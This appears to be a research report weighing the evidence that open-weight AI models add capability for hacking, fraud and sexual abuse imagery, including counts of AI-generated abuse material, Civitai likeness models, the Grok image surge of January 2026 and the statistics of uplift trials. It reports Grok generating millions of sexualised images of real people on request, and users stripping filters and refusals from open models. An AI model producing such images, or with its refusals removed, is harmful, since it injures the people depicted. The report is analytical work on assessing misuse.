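Suppose 1,000 hackers use AI, half of them through closed models and half through open-weight models they run privately. If companies discover and report one in ten of those using closed models, the public hears of 50. If investigators identify the model in one in a hundred of the private cases, the public hears of five. Open-weight models would then account for 9% of known cases but 50% of actual ones. Nobody knows the real chances of discovery, so nobody can correct the published counts.

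Investigators often learn about private use only by accident. OpenAI knew about the Chinese teams' local models because one person edited his reports in ChatGPT. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the users of a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research automating phishing with DeepSeek, which revealed their interest to OpenAI. A group that used only DeepSeek on its own servers would not have appeared in OpenAI's records.

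Recorded Future (2024) found fewer traces of AI on CopyCop's sites after researchers and journalists had written about them, and took this as a sign that the operators were hiding their use of AI. Published cases are also not a random sample, even of closed-model misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, which would tend to make the typical criminal user of Claude seem more capable than they are.

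Evidence that does not depend on AI companies could reduce this bias. Police could record every model and AI account they find on suspects' devices, and also record when they find none. These records would still miss criminals who avoid arrest, but police would have a similar chance of finding a downloaded model and a ChatGPT history. With enough cases, they could estimate how many arrested fraudsters or hackers used downloaded models and how many used hosted ones. They could also compare what suspects achieved before and after starting to use a model, which would come closer to measuring uplift.

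Investigators can identify a model directly from a malware sample when the malware contacts the model during an attack, as LAMEHUG did. A sample provides less information about models used beforehand to help write the code, as in Google's unidentified case. It also does not establish who made the malware or whether anyone used it against a victim. ESET, for example, correctly found that a piece of ransomware used an open-weight model, and was wrong only about where the ransomware came from.

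Forum records can show what criminals buy and recommend, but some sellers lie about their products. Anthropic found one group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' passwords. Researchers therefore need to test which model a service runs instead of relying on its advertisement.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) left four decoy servers open to the internet for 84 days. The decoys imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Nearly 20,000 real Ollama servers were similarly exposed, and a stranger who finds one may be able to use its model at the owner's expense. The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated scans, but some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners or get the model to use software tools.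 The decoys ran no real model, so visitors who wanted to use one had little reason to stay. The study therefore shows that people look for exposed open-weight models, but gives little idea of what crimes they would commit with them.

### October 2026 as a test

Individual cases cannot show whether open-weight models have made cyberattacks worse overall, but a sudden rise in damage after a powerful release might. More than a month after Z AI published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He used this to argue that the world would have been more or less fine with an open-weight Mythos, in contrast to warnings such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

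A few weeks later, many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in a short period that some people called Black October. They included flaws known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a major security incident, but Lambert gave it little weight because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts. He took reports that emergency security teams were overstretched as a sign that the system was working.

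On 30 October he reconsidered his use of the word "fine". He now distinguishes the extra security work he expects from a failure of public infrastructure, which would count against him. This makes his view easier to test, but he drew the distinction after the disclosures had begun. Some of his critics had likewise told him that AI safety researchers never predicted a true disaster. Both sides could therefore claim to have been right about October.

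Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but finds that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share suggests that attackers are not exploiting the new flaws at an unusually high rate, but the number of exploited flaws can still rise. If 1.4% applies to both years' totals, that number rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. This would not mean that the damage doubled, because a flaw used against one company counts the same as a flaw used against thousands. Attackers may also exploit some of October's flaws later, and victims can take months to discover a break-in.

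None of this isolates the effect of open weights. A rise in disclosures partly reflects successful defence, since researchers usually report a flaw so that someone can fix it, and many of those researchers used closed models. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws since April. Owners often need months to prepare a fix, so some of October's disclosures may have come from work that began before GLM-5.3 existed. Attackers also had access to closed models, as Anthropic's cases show.

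To estimate GLM-5.3's effect, researchers would need to know what attacks would have occurred that autumn if its weights had not been released. They could get somewhat closer by recording which models attackers used, where they can tell, and how soon the first attack followed each security fix. If that interval shortened after GLM-5.3's release, it would be consistent with Epoch AI's success in turning Firefox fixes into working attacks. But closed models were improving over the same months, so researchers would still need evidence from the attacks that the attackers had used an open-weight model.

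## Sexual abuse imagery: where open models clearly added capability

The evidence of added capability is much stronger for sexual imagery than for hacking or propaganda. Since 2022, people have used downloadable image models to make realistic sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. No one has run a controlled trial, which would be unethical and in many countries illegal. The evidence comes from counts of the images, the model files people share, and what offenders write to one another.

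### The first findings, 2023

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) was an early report on the problem from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, and Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. Enthusiasts had been quickly improving open-weight image models, especially at producing realistic adult pornography, and other people were using the same models to make child sexual abuse material. Thiel and colleagues expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon. Kapoor and colleagues later graded this analysis favourably.

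In December 2023 the Observatory reported that abuse images were also present in LAION-5B, an index of billions of online pictures. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open-weight image models. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the investigation found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. Fortune (2023) reported that anti-abuse researchers had until then thought the models learned to produce such images only from legal material.

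The discovery does not show how much these images contributed. They made up fewer than one in a million entries, and the models might have had the same ability without them. Hendrix (2023), introducing an interview with Thiel, expressed only concern that the images may have contributed.

LAION withdrew its dataset and later released a version with thousands of links removed (404 Media, *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2024). This could not change the models that developers had already trained and published. About a year after the discovery, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) recorded more than three million downloads a month of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on the original data.

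### Counts from the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, published its first report on AI in October 2023. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites the foundation as having found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images in 2023. That figure is not comparable with the later ones, which include only images and videos that the foundation's analysts judged to show realistic abuse.

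| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the count |

The video figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), and Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the last two figures for images. The 2024 image figure is an estimate. The foundation put its 2025 total at 8,029 images and videos, which it described in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) as 14% more than the year before. That implies a 2024 total of about 7,000, nearly all of it still images. (The separate counts for 2025 add up to slightly less than 8,029, but the difference is too small to matter.)

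The 14% rise therefore combines a fall of about a third in the number of still images in 2025 with an increase in videos from almost none to thousands. As headlines reported in October 2026, the foundation found more AI-generated images in six months than in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the half-year figure is slightly below the total for 2024. The figure also leaves out video, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show whether the growth in videos has continued.

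The video figures are the clearest sign of a new capability. The counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, but changes in searching or reporting are unlikely to explain a 265-fold increase. The growth was already visible by mid-2025. The Japan Times reported 1,286 videos in the first half of that year, up from two in the first half of 2024. The foundation also placed 65% of the AI-generated videos it found in 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

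The growth figure for the same year depends heavily on what is counted. The number of reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A single report can lead to many images. Figures of 14%, 154% and, for videos alone, 26,385% are all accurate descriptions of that year's growth.

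All these figures probably understate the amount in circulation. The foundation cannot see what people keep on their own devices or exchange over encrypted networks. Its analysts say they can sometimes identify an image as synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened. As generated images become more realistic, analysts may count more of them as photographs. But AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse material the foundation deals with.

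### What the American totals include

In the United States, companies and members of the public send reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Very few of the 2025 reports are known to involve AI-generated abuse images, although the 1.5 million figure is often quoted as a measure of them.

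| What the reports concerned in 2025 | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material that Amazon found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users attempting to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |

Amazon had been checking data collected to train its models against records of known abuse images. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), the company attributes 99.97% of its reports to these scans and says it deliberately set a low threshold, which produced many false positives. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Amazon sent about 380,000 of the nearly half a million AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and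 by Amazon's own account none concerned AI-generated material. Photographs of real abuse in training data are not evidence of what people have done with image models.

Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), many of these do not establish what role AI played, and reports do not correspond to individual images or victims. The 7,000 reports about people who generated or possessed AI-made material are less than 0.5% of the total that includes Amazon's reports.

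Even those 7,000 reports are poor evidence about open-weight models. They over-represent hosted services, as AI companies' reports on hackers do, because someone who runs an image model on their own computer produces no report unless they upload or send the images somewhere that checks for such images.

### Models made to depict real adults

For adults, the best evidence is a count of models instead of images. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a website where people share image models, for every variant tagged "Celebrity". A variant is an open-weight model that somebody has adapted, in this case to depict a particular person. They found 34,439 variants, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Users uploaded almost 2,400 more in December 2024 alone.

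Of the hundred most popular, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians, but others were much less well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled 2,083 as depicting real people, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the subject's consent.

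It is much harder to tell how many of these variants people used for sexual images. On Civitai, users had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". In the hand-labelled set, about one in eight of the models depicting real people were openly sexual, mostly because their subjects worked in pornography. These figures could be too low, since Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people and uploaders have a reason to be discreet. A variant made for harmless portraits can also produce sexual images when someone else uses it. Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count the pictures that other people made on their own computers.

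The study also provides some evidence on what a new release adds when people already have an older open-weight model. Black Forest Labs published Flux in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion became popular, and uploads of celebrity variants jumped that month. By December, people had downloaded Flux variants of real people from Civitai about 720,000 times, compared with 760,000 downloads of the equivalent Stable Diffusion variants over a much longer period. Total uploads need not have risen if users had only switched from Stable Diffusion to Flux. Uploads were already growing before August, so Flux may not explain the whole increase, but it seems to have made this kind of misuse easier than Stable Diffusion had.

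### Links between the images and open models

The strongest evidence linking open-weight models to abuse imagery is the model files themselves. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts examined one dark web forum and found 202 models for producing abuse material, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims or child actors. People can adapt a model in this way, share it and run it offline only if they have its weights, so these files would almost certainly not exist without published image models. Some of the models were for video, which connects at least part of the recent growth in abuse videos to open-weight models. However, analysts cannot tell from the files how many people used the models or what share of the images in circulation the models produced.

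Offenders' own discussions also suggest that they prefer open models. *Harm without limits* calls these models "the tool of choice" for people who generate abuse material. Its analysts have seen offenders warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because a company might record their activity and trace them. Some forums ban members who try these services. This is good evidence of what these offenders prefer, since they were advising each other and not trying to persuade an outsider.

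The foundation's observations are weaker evidence about everyone else, because they come from particular dark web communities. Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching "tipping point"* reports that the foundation found 99% of the AI-generated material in one six-month period on the open web. Many of the people responsible may be less careful. In South Korea, where thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated in 2024, more than 80% of those the police arrested were teenagers. A schoolboy who wants to humiliate a classmate probably uses an app that does the work for him rather than comparing the privacy of different models. That app may run an open-weight model, in which case openness contributed to the harm without the user knowing it.

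Some images also carry traces of the software and model that produced them. These traces are direct evidence about that image, but their absence means little because people can remove them. Images that still have traces are unlikely to be typical, so investigators cannot use them to calculate what share of the material came from open-weight models.

Closed services have also produced abusive images, as Grok did in January 2026, so not all of this harm comes from open-weight models. But the evidence supports the conclusion, which Casper and colleagues also reached, that modified open-weight models are the main tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The sources for that conclusion overlap somewhat. For example, Portnoff co-wrote both the 2023 Stanford paper and the 2025 paper on harms, and the foundation draws on the 2025 paper.

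### Accepting the inference without a trial

A trial would compare people who had an open-weight image model with people who had something else. For this kind of misuse, researchers can say a good deal about how people without the open-weight model would have done.

Most people would have managed much less with only older tools. Hawkins and colleagues note that demand for sexual images of real people is not new and that some people used Photoshop to meet it. But Photoshop takes more skill, and the user has to start over with each picture, whereas someone with a finished variant can produce as many as they like. Hardly anyone had another way to make realistic video. Analysts at the foundation received 13 synthetic abuse videos in 2024, which suggests that people could rarely make them with the tools they had until then.

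Filters on closed services sometimes fail, but offenders' warnings to one another show that fear of being traced deters at least some of them from using those services. The remaining comparison is with older open-weight models, and the effect of Flux on Civitai suggests that a better release can still add capability beyond theirs.

This is why Kapoor and colleagues and Lambert, who question how much misuse capability open language models have added, accept that open image models have added a good deal. They had reasons to look hard for a flaw in the argument. Rejecting it would require assuming that people who share these model files, and tell others to use them, could have done about as well without them.

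Hosting sites can make the files harder to find. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants for realistic images of children on Civitai, which publicly reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material. The site was also hosting tens of thousands of celebrity variants, so the difference seems to be due to what it chose to enforce. Enforcement protects people from casual misuse, but it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, and determined offenders can exchange models elsewhere, as they did on the forum with 202 models.

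The British government has moved to let approved bodies, including the Internet Watch Foundation, test whether AI models can produce abuse material. Such tests could show what a model can do before its developer publishes it. They would not measure uplift, which requires comparing what people can do with and without the model, but it is seldom in doubt that image models add capability.

### Offenders, displacement and contact abuse

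Nobody knows how many people make this material. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child, so its totals don't measure the number of offenders or victims. Some discussions where offenders share models have had tens of thousands of views, but one person can account for many of them. The celebrity variants on Civitai came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, and about half the accounts uploaded only one. A small number of committed people may supply a much larger audience, but the download count doesn't show how large that audience is.

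It is also unclear how much of the new material has replaced older kinds of fakes. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, these include images that people may have made with ordinary editing software. A child who finds such a picture usually can't tell how it was made. If some people who used open-weight models would otherwise have used Photoshop, the models added fewer images than they produced. Replacement is less likely to explain the growth in video, because there were so few earlier fake videos to replace.

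The effect on contact abuse, meaning the physical abuse of children, is the most important unknown. The foundation knows of no evidence that synthetic images could give offenders a harmless substitute, as some people have suggested. Citing Ó Ciardha and colleagues, it argues that the images are more likely to reinforce a sexual interest in children and may lead some viewers to escalate. It also cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it.

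Those answers are alarming, but they concern abuse material in general and were given before AI-generated images were widespread. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the material's effects on respondents from the interests that led them to it. Researchers do not yet know whether synthetic images have raised the number of children offenders physically abuse, or by how much.

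The images harm children and survivors whatever the answer turns out to be. The foundation has found freely available models that offenders trained on pictures of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and anyone with a copy of the models can still make new images of her.

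## Why image models and language models gave different results

Open-weight image models clearly made sexual abuse imagery easier to produce, while most studies of open language models have found gains that were small, uncertain or limited to work on a computer. Openness alone cannot explain the difference, because people can download, retrain and privately run both kinds of model. The most likely explanation is that an image model does nearly everything needed to cause the harm, while until recently a language model usually did only one part, often one that people could already manage.

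### Harm in one step or in several

A fake sexual picture of a real person can do harm as soon as someone shares it. A written answer about a pathogen harms nobody unless its reader goes on to get materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. If a task has five necessary steps, the chance of completing it is:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance of completing one step once the earlier ones are done. The table gives invented figures for someone with only the internet, and for the same person with two different models.

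| Step | Internet only | Model that helps with one step | Model that helps with three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what to do | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Getting the materials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Doing the practical work | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Correcting mistakes | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Using the result undetected | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole task | 1% | 1.25% | 7.5% |

A model that supplies perfect information raises the overall chance by only a quarter of a percentage point, because people using the internet already completed the information step four times in five. If the model also helps with the practical work and with correcting mistakes, the gains multiply, making the overall chance 7.5 times as high (1.25 × 2 × 3). Older models mainly supplied information, so evidence that they added little is a poor guide to models that can also troubleshoot.

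Making an abusive image has several steps too, but most of them were already easy. Suppose an offender has a 99% chance of finding a photograph of the victim, a 5% chance of turning it into a convincing fake by hand, and a 99% chance of sharing it. The overall chance of success is about 5%. If a model raises the chance of making a convincing fake to 90%, the overall chance rises to 88%. The model's effect depends less on the number of steps than on whether it helps with the one that stops most people.

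Results from language models alone fit this explanation. Language models helped beginners a great deal in Zhang and colleagues' written tests but little in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. The difference between the image and language model results therefore depends partly on whether the task can be completed on a computer.

### What people could do before

A model also adds more capability when the older method is bad. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tools people had for faking images before 2022. Photoshop took time and experience, and early image generators often produced obviously artificial pictures. For someone seeking information about biology or hacking, the older method was a search engine, which is fast and needs little skill.

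This explanation is mostly right, but it understates how capable some older image tools were. Kapoor and colleagues cite a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020, two years before the first powerful open-weight image models. Its users didn't need to know how to edit a picture, so this kind of abuse was already easy. Later models made the images more realistic and could put a particular person into almost any scene.

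Search engines are not always a strong alternative to language models. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, beginners with only the internet failed nearly all the virology questions, perhaps because they could not find the information or recognise what mattered. The argument that models add little because the information is already online was stronger for models that mostly repeated published facts than it is for models that can apply those facts to a particular problem.

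### Small models that were good enough

Image models were small enough to run at home, and small language models ran on laptops. Both were also easy to retrain. Kamachee and colleagues describe a technique, released within weeks of the first Stable Diffusion model in 2022, that could teach an image model a person's appearance from three to five pictures. Small language models could be cheaply retrained to stop refusing requests. Cheap hardware and easy retraining can therefore explain the different results only if they were more useful for images than for text.

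The results probably differed because image models could already do all that an offender needed. By 2023, even a small one could make a convincing photograph, whereas the altered Llama 2 in Gopal and colleagues' hackathon complied with requests but was unreliable. Retraining an image model on someone's face also gave it a new harmful ability, which removing a language model's refusals did not.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, show that people without powerful hardware at home are less limited than they used to be. They studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post a photograph of someone and ask others to make a sexual image or video from it. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 of these images and videos. A common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, but the main video model needs 24,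 more than many users can get. Videos still made up 34% of the total. A small group of people with the equipment and skill supplied everyone else, and the most prolific member made 780 images and videos.

Language models can spread in the same way, through people who sell criminal chatbots. But someone who posts a request on 4chan gets a finished image, while a chatbot subscriber gets advice or a draft and still has to commit the crime.

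### Requests that closed services refused

Openness makes the most difference when closed services refuse requests that an open model would fulfil. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a closed service in April 2022. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual images past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale.

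Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights four months later. It included a filter for sexual images, which anyone who downloaded the model could switch off. Within months, communities formed to make sexual images of people without their consent. By September 2023, 34 services offering such images were getting more than 24 million visitors, according to figures from the research company Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

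The two models were released around the same time and could both make realistic pictures, so comparing them is useful, but they differed in more than openness. Stable Diffusion's training data contained a great deal of pornography, which may have made it better at producing sexual images. Alibaba's open-weight video model Wan helps to separate the effect of openness from that of training data. Its developers report that they filtered inappropriate material out of the training data, but users retrained the model to make sexual videos. Cui and colleagues attribute 66.5% of the videos on the 4chan board to Wan. The filtering may still have slowed people down, as Kamachee and colleagues argue good safeguards can.

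Closed services have more difficulty refusing harmful requests for text than for images, because software can recognise a naked body in a finished picture, but a fraudulent email may read exactly like a marketing email. When a closed language model already answers such requests, as it apparently did for most of Zhang and colleagues' participants, an open-weight model adds less capability for misuse.

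### Grok in January 2026

Closed services can also produce a lot of abusive imagery, which suggests that openness is not its main cause. Grok, a closed model, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They date the surge to when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

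Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 1.8 million showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that just over three million were sexualised, including images of men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 images contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. The best estimate is therefore around two million sexualised images of women in nine days, and perhaps three million in eleven days when men and children are included.

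Many of these images were less explicit than the material on 4chan. The campaign group's definition included people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the group did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet the legal definition.

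Governments responded quickly, though few of their investigations have produced a public result. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened inquiries, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. The EU began a formal investigation on 26 January, announced in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and it was still open in early December. By mid-October, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

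On 2 December 2026 the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), companies must build in adequate safeguards before they offer a system in the EU. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people with AI were still accessible in the EU when the ban began.

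The table sets Grok beside the three earlier models.

| Model | Access | Safeguards | Known use for sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Closed | Filters on training data, requests and images | No evidence of large-scale use |
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | Open-weight | A filter that users could switch off | Widespread |
| Wan | Open-weight | Filtered training data, which users could retrain around | Two-thirds of AI videos on one 4chan board |
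| Grok on X (January 2026) | Closed | Weak | Millions of sexualised images in under two weeks |

Grok's case shows that weak safeguards and easy access are enough for abuse on this scale, even without open weights. Vergnolle notes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the missing safeguards were a choice. Determined users can always remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are published, but a company that keeps its weights private may still fail to build any safeguards. An open-weight model added almost nothing for someone who wanted a picture of a classmate in a bikini that week, because Grok would make one for free.

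Openness still affects how long the problem lasts. On 8 January, X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images, and it later blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. Nobody can impose such limits on Stable Diffusion. Cui and colleagues found that 4chan users shared nearly all their sexual image models through one archive, and that the models remained available even though the original hosts had deleted 63% of them at least once. However, X's control helped only as far as X used it. The January restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, and Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

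The 4chan data also suggest that closed services had not replaced open models. Cui and colleagues began collecting the data on 27 January, shortly after X introduced its restrictions, and attributed 42.4% of fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. They found only a few cases of people getting round the restrictions of general-purpose services. But their model figures exclude photographs in which AI had altered only the clothing, because their software could not reliably identify which model was used. Grok was known for this kind of edit, so the study may understate its share.

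### Language models that finish the job

Language models differ less from image models when they run as agents and complete the steps themselves. Hacking is the clearest case. GLM-5.3 did the part that normally takes an expert when it turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Its output was a finished tool, much as an image model's output is a finished picture.

Some of the reasons Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 for treating the two cases differently still hold. A company can use a hacking model to find and fix a security flaw before anyone attacks, but a woman whose colleague has made a fake picture of her cannot use an image model to undo it. She can ask websites to remove copies, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates such removals, but copies may survive on private channels. A hacking model and an image model could therefore add equally to what attackers can do and still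 cause very different amounts of harm.

Scams are somewhere in between. A model can write the first message, answer the victim's doubts and keep dozens of conversations going, all of which used to take a fraudster's time. The fraudster still needs contact details, a way past spam filters and a way to collect the money. Established criminals already have these, so the time conversations take may be their main limit, and a model could help them a great deal. A beginner without them would gain much less. With image models, people without skills gained the most.

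Models have been able to write finished propaganda for years, but propagandists still need readers. A model that could also run convincing accounts and build an audience would help with the step that limits them most. Biological weapons still differ most from the image case, because people have to do most of the laboratory work.

### Harms that investigators can see

The strongest objection is that the contrast could partly reflect what investigators can observe. They can count fake images, but they may never learn that someone planned a fraud with a language model on a private computer.

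Even for image models, counting the cases that were easiest to find gave a poor picture of who was being harmed. Earlier research suggested that only 4.7% of targets were not celebrities. On the 4chan board, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. Cui and colleagues argue that researchers had overlooked these people because each appears in only a few items, the images rarely spread beyond the original thread, and journalists seldom report their cases. The difference may also reflect the choice of site, since a marketplace studied earlier allowed only celebrity targets.

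The objection is much weaker against controlled trials, because researchers can see every participant's result, including those that would go unnoticed outside the trial. Hong and colleagues measured beginners' success directly and found that models had little clear effect on it. The lack of a mass-casualty attack is also informative because such an attack would be hard to miss, but it doesn't rule out failed attempts or plans in progress.

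The objection is hard to answer for fraud and routine hacking. These crimes were common before language models, and an increase in their number or quality could have many causes. The victim of a well-written scam usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

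## What these study designs can and cannot detect

A controlled trial avoids the problem of unseen crime, because researchers record every participant's result. It can still miss a real effect if it has too few participants, or if its design limits how much the group with the model can benefit from it. Most of the trials that found little or no uplift have at least one of these weaknesses. Other common weaknesses exaggerate uplift, so a flawed study does not necessarily underestimate it.

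### How often a small trial misses a real effect

Reflection's trial of Beam had ten people in each group. Suppose another trial of that size compares a model with the internet alone, and the model truly raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%. Researchers often analyse such small numbers with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the total number of successes between the groups at least as unevenly as observed. If that probability is below 5%, counting gaps in either direction, they call the difference statistically significant.

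When nobody in the control group succeeds, at least five people with the model must succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. Chance would produce a gap that large 3.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a gap of four. The table gives the number needed for each control result and the chance of getting it.

| Successes in the control group | Chance of that result | Successes needed with the model | Chance of at least that many | Chance of both |
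|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 5 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 7 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 8 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 9 or 10 | 0.2% or less | Under 0.1% |

The last column adds up to about 15%, which is the trial's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a fourfold increase in success. Even if the model raised the success rate to 70%, a third of such trials would miss the increase.

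The test itself is part of the problem. With two groups of ten and a yes-or-no outcome, only a few P values are possible, as *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* shows by simulation. The test's false-alarm rate therefore stays below the 5% limit, a property that *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* calls conservatism. If the model in this example had no effect and everyone had a 10% chance of success, the test would raise a false alarm in about one trial in 900, instead of one in 20. A less strict test would help a little, but twenty people provide little information under any analysis.

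Most researchers aim for a power of at least 80%. The next table gives roughly how many people that takes with Fisher's test.

| Success with internet only | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40 |
| 10% | 20% | 220 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% | 1,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,500 |

The 6.6% is the control group's success rate in the main laboratory trial, run by Hong and colleagues. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group would have been plenty to detect a difference that large. Because so few people finished, they later estimated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised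 it to about 17%. The trial was the largest of its kind, but it would probably have missed a near-doubling of the success rate.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by researchers at Los Alamos, suggests a different rule for how many people should be given the model. It argues that if an attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, a study should give the model to at least 100 people, so that it can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people, and the study would still need a control group to tell whether the model caused the success.

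*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. The stricter threshold protects against false alarms, but it would raise the required sample in the second row from 220 people to about 360. A safety trial that cannot add participants would be more likely to miss a real danger.

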